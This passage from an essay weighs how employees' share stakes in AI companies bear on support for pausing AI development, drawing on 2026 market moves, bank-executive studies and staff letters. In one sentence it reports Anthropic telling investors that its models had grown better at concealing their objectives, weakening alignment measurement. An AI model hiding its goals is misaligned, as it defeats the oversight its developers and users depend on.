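Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, says the company replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but nonbinding, recurring risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and industry-wide recommendations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained the change to Time by saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted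 in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026).

In terms of the table, Kaplan was arguing that d is small when one company pauses and the rest do not. He is right, as Tech Trenches concedes, but the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic had plenty of competitors. The biggest change since then was in Anthropic's valuation, which Tech Trenches puts at about $4 billion when the company made the promise and $380 billion in the month it withdrew it. Tech Trenches adds that this doesn't prove the rise caused the withdrawal.

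The arithmetic gives a reason to suspect a connection, even if nobody acted in bad faith. The break-even condition for shares is the same at any valuation, but the trade-off between shares and survival changes as the valuation rises. In 2024, when Anthropic was granting options at an average of $1.30 a share, a holding that would be worth $10 million at the listing was worth about $157,000. On the same forecast, a pause that cut extinction risk by five points and the shares' value by a fifth was then worth supporting if the holder valued her life at more than about $1 million. By the listing, she needed to value it at $65 million. Richer people value their lives more, so the real change is smaller. Even so, a promise that cost staff little when they made it had become one of the most expensive in the industry.

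The new policy does not rule out a pause. The newsletter Memorandum describes a "dual condition" under which Anthropic would stop only if it were the leading developer and faced a material risk of catastrophe. This makes some economic sense. A leader has the most room to slow down before customers leave, so its k is higher, and if the most capable models are the most dangerous, its pause also removes more of the danger. But the condition may rarely apply. TechCentral.ie notes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long. A company could also be a close second with a very dangerous model, and under this condition it would continue.

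Anthropic has since backed coordination. Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a global mechanism for a coordinated pause. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined him, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* Based on the table, a shareholder would want this, but someone who cared only about safety might ask for it too.

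Anthropic warned investors that its caution might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. It presented this as a business risk and did not promise any particular delay. Mowshowitz concluded from the same document that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, but he also thinks the document understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, buyers of the shares may be underestimating the chance of a pause. Anthropic's releases have not noticeably slowed yet. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two months after Amodei's call, Observer notes. But it advertised them mainly as cheaper and faster, so they are weak evidence that it has ignored him.

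### One employee's opinion

All of this assumes that the employee decides whether the pause happens, but she is one of about 5,300 people at a company whose founders hold half the votes. Suppose that speaking up for a pause raises the chance of it happening by one in 10,000, which is probably an overestimate for most staff.

If a pause would cost her $3.3 million on average and cut her risk of extinction by five percentage points, supporting it costs her $326 in expected share value, less than a day's pay for the administrative assistant job Anthropic advertised in 2024. Her support also improves her chance of survival by one in 200,000. Both effects are 10,000 times smaller than those of the pause itself, so their ratio is the same. She should still favour the pause if she values her life at more than $65 million, though so little is at stake for her that the answer hardly matters.

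Other consequences of speaking are likely to matter far more. Suppose she has another $5 million of unvested shares, and that arguing publicly for a pause carries a 1 per cent risk of losing her job. The expected loss is $50,000, about 150 times the $326 she loses through the share price. Her manager's or friends' opinion of her could also easily outweigh the $326. An employee may stay silent to protect her career, or sign a letter to go along with her colleagues, so neither choice is strong evidence of what she thinks a pause would do to her shares.

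If 1,200 people each raised the chance of a pause by one in 10,000, together they would raise it by 12 percentage points. If each held a $10 million stake, each would expect to lose about $390,000 and gain 0.6 percentage points in their chance of survival. But almost all of that loss would come from the other 1,199 signing, and refusing to sign would save any one of them only $326.

Resigning is different because the employee would be certain to lose her $5 million of unvested shares. If her departure also raised the chance of a pause by one in 10,000, she would be paying $5 million to improve her own odds of survival by one in 200,000, which makes sense only if she values her life at $1 trillion or more. Even if resigning had a hundred times the effect of an opinion, she would have to value her life at $10 billion or more.

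The result is very different if she counts other people's lives. Improving eight billion people's chance of survival by one in 200,000 saves 40,000 lives on average, which works out at $125 per life. That figure is reliable only if the guess of one in 10,000 is, and the true effect could be zero if the company replaced her with someone equally able, or harmful if it replaced her with someone less careful. Still, someone who resigns from a company like this over safety can hardly be doing it to protect her shares or herself.

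## What markets did when AI leaders called for a slowdown

The example employee had to guess how much of her shares' value would survive a pause. Share prices offer a check on such guesses because they move when investors learn something new. When a slowdown becomes more likely, AI shares should rise if investors think it protects AI companies and fall if they think it mainly reduces their sales.

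A share price can reflect only part of the case for a pause, because traders who fear extinction can't profit from being right. It can reflect the lost sales and lower spending expected from a pause, and a smaller chance that an accident ruins the company.

Investors have had two good occasions to react. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies to slow down, and stock exchanges next opened on Monday. On 30 November, Anthropic, by then a listed company, delayed training its next model.

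### The first trading day after the essay

Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. International Business Times' *Global Tech Stocks Tumble as AI Leaders' Slowdown Warnings Spook Investors* quotes Amodei as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Shares that depend on AI spending fell anyway. Most prices below are closing prices from The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and, for Intel, the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. The prices for cloud and internet companies are from late that morning, as compared in Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

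| Group | Move on 14 September | What slower progress could mean for the group | Implication for a developer's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD more than −4%, Intel −6% | Customers order fewer chips | Unclear, since both costs and growth would fall |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Its OpenAI shares are worth less | Bad |
| Cloud and internet companies | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% | They spend less, or catch up with the leaders | Good or bad, depending on which |
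| Software companies | Adobe +5.3%, Intuit +5.5%, Autodesk +7.8% | AI products take fewer of their customers | Bad |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since their sector closed 2.79 per cent higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell only 0.5 per cent, and more of its members rose than fell. Investors were moving money between stocks more than they were taking it out of the market.

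Anthropic and OpenAI were not listed, so they had no public share price that morning. Private sales of their shares were too slow and restricted to show how one day's news affected their value. The best public evidence therefore comes from companies that supply the developers, own parts of them or compete with them.

**Suppliers.** An index of chip shares fell 5.9 per cent but was still up 57 per cent for the year. Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and power equipment fell further in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Investors evidently expected less spending on AI infrastructure. Lower spending is bad for Nvidia, but an AI developer might earn more if it can spend less because its rivals do too.

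Of the shares in the table, SoftBank's come closest to a share in OpenAI. If OpenAI made up half of SoftBank's value and nothing else changed, a 10.7 per cent fall in SoftBank's shares would mean that investors had cut their valuation of OpenAI by about 21 per cent. The one-half figure is an assumption, and SoftBank's debts would magnify the fall in its shares. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, are less useful because one fell and the other rose, and both have far larger businesses of their own.

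SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic and also supplies it, fell 2 per cent. In a slowdown, it could lose Anthropic as a customer and its own models could be delayed, so the fall can't be attributed to either risk alone.

Analysts disagreed about why shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, a financial services firm, told Roytburg that if progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Revenue would keep coming in while spending fell. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

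These explanations have opposite implications for the employee. Luria's fits a coordinated pause, in which every company slows down and saves money, while Ives's fits a unilateral one, in which Meta gains because Anthropic loses. Even if Luria is right, Anthropic would gain less than Google, because Anthropic has already signed contracts for much of its future computing power. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, raised this problem in The Straits Times, asking "Who pays for all that infrastructure?"

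Software shares rose because investors had feared that AI products would replace those companies' products. Anthropic doesn't get the revenue that Adobe or Workday keeps, so these gains are bad news for AI developers' shareholders. But The Standard notes that software shares had been falling in the preceding days, so part of the rise may have been a recovery.

### Other news that weekend

Monday's prices also reflected news unrelated to AI. Fighting in the Middle East was pushing up oil prices, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5 per cent for the first time in almost three years. High yields hurt the shares of companies whose profits lie far in the future. But the yield had already been 4.96 per cent late on Friday, and Choe reports that it fell back to 4.98 per cent on Monday. A change that small can hardly explain a 5.9 per cent fall in chip shares, and higher rates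 should have hurt software shares too.

The effect of OpenAI's listing delay is harder to separate from that of the essay. In an interview published on the Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026. This delayed a large cash payment that SoftBank might have received, so SoftBank's shares could have fallen even if investors' views of a slowdown had not changed. The two pieces of news also had a common cause, since Altman said that "everything happening with safety" made it an ill-advised time to list. The delay also meant that OpenAI's staff would have to wait longer to sell their shares on the open market, whatever the price.

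President Trump's response probably limited the fall in chip shares. On Sunday he played down the need for government checks, and on Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Investors who believed him would have seen a pause enforced by the US government as less likely. That was good for Nvidia but not clearly good for Anthropic, which would lose more by slowing down alone than alongside its competitors. Luria told the Los Angeles Times that the leading developers were now large enough to encourage and shape regulation, and could use it to keep out competitors. If he is right, Trump was also rejecting rules that might have protected the developers' shareholders.

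Other analysts expected little to change. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said that there would not be "a material slowdown", because developers could keep serving customers with current models while they delayed the next ones. Luria doubted that the companies were slowing at all, because none had announced a halt to training. Investors who agreed with either analyst had little reason to sell, but only Brookhart's view implies that a pause would cost shareholders little, since Luria's was about whether one was happening.

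A rough formula explains why this matters:

change in price ≈ rise in the chance of a slowdown × effect of the slowdown on the price

If the essay raised the chance of a serious slowdown by 10 percentage points, the 5.9 per cent fall in chip shares implies that a slowdown would cut their value by 59 per cent. If it raised the chance by 30 points, the implied cut is about 20 per cent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that some investors weren't sure the fall would last, because nobody agreed on what the slowdown would look like.

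The reaction on 14 September is therefore good evidence that investors expected a slowdown to move profit away from chipmakers, but much weaker evidence of how much value a developer's own shares would lose.

### A prospectus that names existential risk

Two months later, Anthropic had its own share price. Its prospectus, public since 26 October, had named existential risk and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern. Nolan reported that Anthropic also told investors its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result".

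Investors still wanted Anthropic's shares. The company had planned to sell them at $70 to $78 but raised the price to $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50, up 34 per cent, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, Amodei promised to pace training and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported.

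It is tempting to conclude that investors don't care about either extinction or a pause. The opening price can't show this, for several reasons.

Investors had more than three weeks to read the prospectus and two months to read Amodei's essay, so the $83 offer price already reflected both. The jump above it mostly shows how much the company and its banks had underpriced the offer. Buyers in the grey market, where shares trade before a listing, were already paying a premium of about 27 per cent, which implies a price of about $105. The shares opened only about 6 per cent above that.

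Amodei's promise was new, but Anthropic published it after trading had begun. The shares closed at $97.17, 13 per cent below their opening price. It would also be wrong to treat this fall as investors' judgement of the promise, since staff could sell some of their shares that day.

The price could also include a large discount for a pause. Suppose investors saw a one-in-four chance of a pause that would halve the shares' value. They would pay $111.50 for shares that would be worth about $127 if they were certain no pause would happen. Without knowing the $127 value, nobody can tell from the $111.50 price whether the discount is large or zero.

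Finally, few investors set the price. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, about 7 per cent of the company, and the lock-up kept most existing holders from selling, so optimists only had to outbid one another for a small supply. At least one research firm, New Constructs, had argued in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion.

### Anthropic delays its own next model

The delay announced on 30 November was a more direct test because Anthropic's shares were publicly traded. Amodei said the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had caused the decision, and that the company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly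 trained model to help build the next one.

In the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But Anthropic's delay was itself a pause for safety, and it didn't depend on other companies joining in. This counts against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic would slow down only if the industry did.

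The shares rose by almost 16 per cent that day. The table shows the effect on a stake worth $10 million at the offer price.

| Date | Price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $13.4 million |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $11.7 million |
| 25 November, lowest point | $73.85 | $8.9 million |
| 27 November, close | $91.88 | $11.1 million |
| 30 November, close after the delay | $106.45 | $12.8 million |
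| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $14.6 million |

On paper, the employee gained about $1.8 million on the day her company announced a unilateral pause. That gain is far too large for the delay to explain, although the catastrophe argument seems to predict it. In her forecast, arriving six weeks late would cost about 1 per cent of the shares' value, or roughly $120,000. For the delay to have caused the whole 16 per cent rise, six weeks of extra safety work would have had to cut the chance that the shares end up worthless from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent, which isn't plausible.

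Several other factors were pushing the price up. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy. The German-language article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported that the shares had already gained about 11 per cent on the Friday, before the announcement.

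Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 10 per cent, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*. If the discovery helped Anthropic's shares too, investors were treating an alarming ability as a sign of a valuable product. Customers may pay for a model that frightens security experts, at least until it causes an accident and the company has to cover the damage.

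정 thought the delay had increased trust in the company, and also saw bargain-hunting after the shares fell below the offer price. *Anthropic Aktie* suggested that putting safety ahead of speed might help Anthropic with regulators, but conceded that outsiders can't tell which factor made the difference. The only safe inference is that a short unilateral delay didn't frighten investors enough to outweigh the other influences on the share price. Anthropic had released two new models three weeks earlier, so its customers had little reason to leave yet. A delay lasting into the summer would give them more reason to.

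Chip shares also rose on 30 November, by 2.74 per cent on the same index that had dropped 5.9 per cent in September, even though Amodei's second essay went further than his first. It asked lawmakers to block the training of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety kept up. Either investors had decided by November that such calls would not reduce spending on chips, or good news that day outweighed the essay. In either case, the September fall is a poor guide to how a real coordinated pause would affect share prices.

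Disappointing sales seem to have worried investors at least as much as talk of a slowdown. On 3 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion after a lukewarm response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. That was barely higher than two months earlier and almost 20 per cent below the company's target. Nvidia's shares fell almost 5 per cent in overnight trading, more than they had lost on 14 September, and Anthropic's fell about 3 per cent, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

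OpenAI's figures support half of what Brookhart had said about current models. Its customers stayed when a new model disappointed them, but its growth almost stopped, and investors in these companies are paying mostly for growth. A developer that paused alone for several months could end up in a similar position. OpenAI's shares still had no daily price, so its staff could not see how much the missed target had cost them.

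## What banks and field experiments show about stakes and judgement

Share prices reflect what investors expect from a slowdown, but the catastrophe argument also assumes that someone with a fortune in one company will try to keep it from ruin. Economists have tested this assumption on banks, where ruin has already happened and top executives had to report the shares they held and sold.

### Bank chiefs who held on through 2008

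In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) asked whether banks came through the financial crisis better if their chief executives had larger stakes in them. They recorded the shares and options that the chief executives of 95 large American banks held at the end of 2006. The median stake was worth $35.6 million and the average $87.5 million, about as much as many AI company staff have at risk now. They then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, controlling for each bank's size, its recent returns and how highly the market had valued it.

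A chief executive's stake here means the number of dollars they gained when the bank's share price rose by 1 per cent. Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. A stake about 4.7 times as large, which is one standard deviation on the study's scale, was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) 10.5 points lower.

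This doesn't prove that large stakes damage banks. Returns had no reliable link with the percentage of the bank that its chief owned, or with the holdings of the next four executives. Optimism could also explain the pattern, since an optimistic chief keeps more shares and buys more risky mortgages. But if large stakes made people guard against ruin, the banks with the most heavily invested chiefs should have done better, and they didn't. Among the deposit-taking banks, those that entered the crisis with more capital to absorb losses did better.

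More than three-quarters of the bank chief executives reported no share sales in 2007 and 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none who had used a financial contract to hedge against a fall in the share price. The average loss was $31.5 million, about half the value of a chief executive's shares, and the median was $5.1 million. More than 90 per cent of the average loss came from shares the executives never sold.

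The obvious explanation is that the chiefs did not see the crash coming. A stake gives its owner a reason to avoid the dangers she recognises but doesn't help her notice others. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also consider a less innocent explanation, that some chiefs may have kept expanding because they feared losing their jobs if growth stopped. A bank that gave up mortgage securities while its competitors carried on would have been in much the same position as an AI company that pauses alone.

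### What executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman had already sold

The two largest stakes in that sample belonged to James Cayne of Bear Stearns, with $1.06 billion, and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers, with $911.5 million. Both banks collapsed in 2008, and many commentators took the two men's losses as proof that pay had not encouraged recklessness. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) replied that these commentators had left out the money executives took out before the collapse. They used regulatory filings to add up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out from 2000 to 2008.

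| In 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns, top five | Lehman, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds of share sales, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | Nothing |
| Total received | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Gain over the value in 2000 | $664 million | $413 million |

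Shareholders who held their shares throughout those years lost most of their money. Where the filings had gaps, Bebchuk and colleagues counted the missing pay as zero, so the true gains were probably larger.

Cayne and Fuld each lost more than $900 million on paper, measured from the peak share price. But Fuld had received about $523 million from bonuses and share sales since 2000, when his holdings were worth about $301 million. Cayne received $388 million against initial holdings of $360 million. His gain was only about 8 per cent above inflation over nine years, a poor return for an investor, but he still made money even though his bank had failed.

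The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fahlenbrach and Stulz show that bank chiefs kept their shares once the crisis was close, while Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives at two banks had been selling steadily for years before it. Lehman's executives sold 23.5 million shares between 2000 and 2007 and still held 18.8 million at the end, while Bear Stearns' executives sold 8.1 million and held 6.8 million. These totals exclude one executive on each team who had no reported holdings in 2008.

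Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who had foreseen the collapse would have sold everything. They criticise how executives were paid while the banks were building up their exposure to mortgages. Bonuses and share sales rewarded good results in those years, and nobody had to pay the money back when the results turned into losses. Such pay makes it attractive to accept a risk of disaster at some uncertain later date. Bebchuk and colleagues say they haven't shown that it changed anyone's decisions. They also studied only ten people, at two banks already known to have failed. If executives at sound banks sold just as steadily, selling didn't distinguish Lehman from those banks.

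Both banks generally made executives wait five years before they could sell share awards, though Lehman's options often became available sooner. Executives still sold regularly, because after their first five years they had a new batch to sell every year. A longer holding period for AI staff would therefore delay their first sale but have little effect on how regularly they sold after that.

### A failed bank leaves people with money to spend

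When Lehman went bankrupt, Fuld was alive, courts still protected his property and a dollar still bought roughly what it had the week before. The money he had taken out therefore protected him from his bank's failure. An AI employee who had sold some of her shares would have the same protection if a lawsuit ruined her company. Bebchuk and colleagues' worry applies almost unchanged to that kind of disaster.

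It applies only partly to extinction, because cash would not protect her from that. AI staff would also be risking their own lives, unlike bankers who bought mortgages, so the bank studies may overstate how reckless AI staff are.

Banks also had a much thinner cushion against insolvency than Anthropic has. On average, the banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample had about $6.70 of shareholders' tangible capital for every $100 of tangible assets, so a small loss could wipe out the shareholders. Limited liability rewards risk-taking most in that situation. Expectations of a government rescue seem to matter less than one might think, because Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that the link between stakes and profits was no different at the 54 banks that later received government rescue money.

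The largest difference is that many AI staff say they see the danger. If the bankers failed because they did not recognise the risk, people who write about the risk for a living should do better. But someone can believe that AI is dangerous in general and still think their own company is careful, just as many bankers presumably thought mortgages were risky but trusted their own bank's.

### Israelis who received shares before an election

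No one has given people AI shares at random to see whether that changes their support for a pause. The closest study is an experiment in Israel, where the parties in the March 2015 election were divided mainly over peace talks with the Palestinians. *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019) tested whether owning shares makes people more willing to avoid a conflict that hurts the economy.

About six weeks before the election, Jha and Shayo randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters. A control group of 309 received nothing, and the other 1,036 were offered shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth $50 or $100. Some shares were Israeli and some Palestinian, and nearly all tracked a bank, a telephone company or a whole market index. Each week, participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate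 surveys. When they asked participants at the end what researchers might learn from the study, only one mentioned the election.

In the control group, 24.8 per cent voted for parties that favoured restarting talks and 35.8 per cent for parties that were sceptical of them. In the group offered shares, the figures were 30.9 and 31.2 per cent. After allowing for earlier votes, income, religion and other differences, the pro-talks parties gained about 6 points and the sceptical parties lost about 4. The loss is less certain, since a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen if the shares had no effect. The sample also contained extra centrist voters, who change sides easily, and when Jha and Shayo corrected for this, the gain shrank to 4.3 points and the loss grew to 5.1. Among the 943 participants they reached a year later, those offered shares were still 4.9 points more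 likely to intend to vote for a pro-talks party.

Two details of this result don't fit the catastrophe argument that people vote for peace because they own something a war would damage. Jha and Shayo made a third of the shareholders sell out the weekend before the election, and these people moved about twice as far towards the pro-talks parties as those who still held shares. A $50 portfolio also had almost the same effect as a $100 one.

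Participants also had very little money at stake. When opinion polls pointed to a 1 per cent larger vote for the sceptical parties, Israeli shares fell by about 1.6 per cent, so someone with $100 of shares would have lost $1.60, and one vote could not have prevented it. Participants seem to have changed how they saw the country's interests. They followed financial news more closely, and those new to investing became more likely to say that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, though they did not expect to gain more from it themselves. Greater attention to economic issues and higher hopes for the economy explain only about 30 per cent of the increased support for concessions.

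The size of a stake is central to the catastrophe argument, but it made almost no difference in this experiment, perhaps because all the stakes were small. Jha and Shayo say that larger stakes could still give people a direct financial reason to change their votes. An employee with five-sixths of her wealth in one company has far more at stake than someone with $100 in a telephone company.

Which shares people hold may matter even more. Jha and Shayo expected a weaker effect if they had given people large stakes in companies that profit from conflict. The Israeli index they used included only one arms maker, which made up about 3 per cent of its value, so the shareholders' holdings were closer to a diversified pension fund. An AI employee's shares are more like shares in the arms maker, because her company earns its money from the technology that creates the danger.

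War had also lowered Israeli share prices recently enough for investors to remember. Prices fell when peace talks collapsed before the 2014 war in Gaza. No AI disaster has yet lowered AI share prices, but calls for a slowdown have. If people learn about politics from watching their investments, someone who owned chip shares in September 2026 would have learned to fear a pause. An Anthropic employee might have learned the opposite on 30 November, when the company's shares jumped as it delayed its next model.

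Jha and Shayo found no effect on votes among people living in the West Bank or the Jerusalem region, both of which include land that Israel might give up in a peace agreement. The samples from both regions are small, and religious voters, common in both, tend to stay loyal to their own parties. Still, the result suggests that a little financial education has the least effect on people who already have a large stake in one answer.

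### Estimates that suit the person making them

A stake can affect what people believe as well as what they do. This matters because the employee's view of a pause depends on her own guesses about danger.

In one experiment, people imagined that they and a colleague had done the same job, one for seven hours and the other for ten. The seven-hour worker had been paid $25, and participants were asked what the ten-hour worker deserved. Those who imagined working ten hours said $35.24 on average, and those who imagined working seven said $30.29. Both groups had the same facts, but each group's average favoured itself, which psychologists call self-serving bias.

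Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) reviews studies in which this bias cost people money. In their experiments on legal disputes, they randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant and had them read extensive material about the case. The bias was an important reason why some pairs failed to settle. It arose because people gave more weight to information that helped their own side, and the researchers were able to reduce it. Their field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards found the same bias in real pay negotiations.

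The laboratory evidence is persuasive because participants were randomly assigned to play plaintiffs or defendants, so the two groups were similar. Among AI staff, it is hard to separate the effect of holding shares from the fact that optimists are more likely to join AI companies and to keep their shares.

A modest bias would be enough to change an employee's conclusion. The example employee could accept a fall of up to 5.9 per cent in her shares' value for a pause that cut the chance of their ending worthless from 20 to 15 per cent. If she persuaded herself that the pause would instead cut that chance from 10 to 7.5 per cent, she could accept a fall of only 2.7 per cent. She could do this without denying the danger or saying anything she knew to be false.

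The argument that a unilateral pause achieves little, because rivals would carry on, is a good candidate for this kind of bias, since it is the conclusion that best suits the shareholders of a leading company. The argument may well be correct, and bias wouldn't show that it is wrong, but outsiders have a reason to examine it more carefully. The same caution applies to critics, because somebody who has built a career on warning about AI has a stake in the danger being real.

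The bankers misjudged even with tens of millions of dollars at stake, so people may also misjudge questions their lives depend on. An AI employee has less reason than the bankers did to correct a mistaken view about a pause, because her opinion has almost no effect on whether one happens. She would lose far more by misjudging when to sell her shares, so she probably thinks harder about that.

Share prices may also affect how optimistic staff feel from day to day. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets inside Google, where employees bet on questions such as whether projects would finish on time. On average the bets were too optimistic about the company, especially just after its shares had risen. Experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism, so practice helps. But those traders learned within months whether they were wrong, and nobody can practise forecasting an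 AI catastrophe that way. If Anthropic's staff are like Google's, they would have felt surer of their next model in early December than in late November, when the shares were much cheaper, even if the company had announced no extra safety work in between.

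## What staff with large stakes have said and done about pauses

AI staff have not been through anything like the 2008 financial crisis, but several times they have had to take sides on questions that affected both their shares and the safety of their products. Their choices are a rough test of the catastrophe and capital arguments, as long as each makes predictions that could turn out wrong.

### Predictions that could fail

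If staff mainly fear that their shares will end up worthless, support for a pause is likely to be strongest among those who own many shares and think AI is very dangerous, even if only their own company would stop. If they mainly want to keep capital for a world without wages, they are likely to hold on to their shares, resist a unilateral pause and tolerate a coordinated one. Alternatively, shares may matter little compared with people's beliefs about AI, their loyalty to colleagues and their careers.

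| Choice | Catastrophe argument | Capital argument | Beliefs, loyalty and careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Large holders who see great danger support it | Large holders resist it most | Support depends on views about danger and rivals |
| Coordinated pause | Strong support | Tolerance | Support depends on beliefs and on what colleagues do |
| Selling shares | The most worried sell first | Staff keep their shares | Staff sell for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house |
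| Leaving before shares vest | Rare | Very rare | A few people do it |

Support for a coordinated pause is consistent with every column, so it does little to distinguish between them. The evidence on selling is also ambiguous, because Anthropic staff mostly kept their shares in early 2026, as the capital argument predicts, but expected a better price within months. Evidence on unilateral pauses and early departures is more useful because the predictions differ there.

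The break-even condition for a pause doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so a larger stake should make people push harder for whichever side they are already on. Testing this properly would require asking staff how much they own, how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would accept a pause at their own company.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of what AI company staff with large stakes think about a pause. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports on a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, in which 68 per cent backed halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and 25 per cent opposed it. Few of those voters can have held large stakes in AI companies, so many people favour a pause for reasons unrelated to a stake, though staff might answer quite differently.

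### The staff revolt at OpenAI in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). The board reinstated Altman, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

The staff had a financial stake in the outcome. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer at a valuation of $86 billion, and investors might well have abandoned the offer if the company had collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman's return, and The Information reported that OpenAI widened it to include former employees.

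Staff complained in their letter that directors had told executives even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. The board had not proposed a pause, but the company's destruction would be worse for a shareholder than any unilateral pause, so we would expect staff to fight it if the capital argument is right.

Employees who admired Altman or thought the board incompetent also had reason to sign, however much equity they held. The threat to leave put that equity at risk, because OpenAI would have been worth little without its staff. An employee who cared only about the share sale would still have signed if she expected the board to back down, and Microsoft's offer of jobs at matching pay limited her loss if it didn't.

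If shares had been the main motive, people with more to sell should have been more likely to sign. But almost everyone signed, even though OpenAI had been hiring quickly and many of the 770 probably had little or nothing vested. In a company that small, a refusal would also have stood out. The revolt fits the capital argument, but loyalty and peer pressure explain it just as well.

Both companies made short unilateral pauses in 2026. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI said it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. Anthropic put off training its next model on 30 November. Nobody reported a staff revolt against either decision, which is slight evidence against the prediction that staff will resist pauses.

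This is only weak evidence because neither pause cost staff much money. In the example employee's forecast, a six-week delay lowers the value of her shares by about 1 per cent, and Anthropic's shares rose that day. A halt of six months or more, with rivals still training, would be a much better test, but no leading company has tried one.

### A letter for people who disagree about pausing

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" drew more than 1,100 signatures on its first day. Its signers wanted the tools for slowing AI development, not an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Mowshowitz admires how the drafters attracted so many people. They separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and avoided spelling out the full extent of the danger.

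Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the result was too soft. He objected that ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while many signers meant the end of humanity.

This vagueness makes a signature hard to interpret. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signers and the 70 comments they had left by 28 July. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement a bit "conflicted" because he distrusted government control of the technology. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The Decoder concluded that the signers don't agree with one another. Peter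 Wildeford's remark to Nolan that signers "don't want a pause" is therefore true of only some of them.

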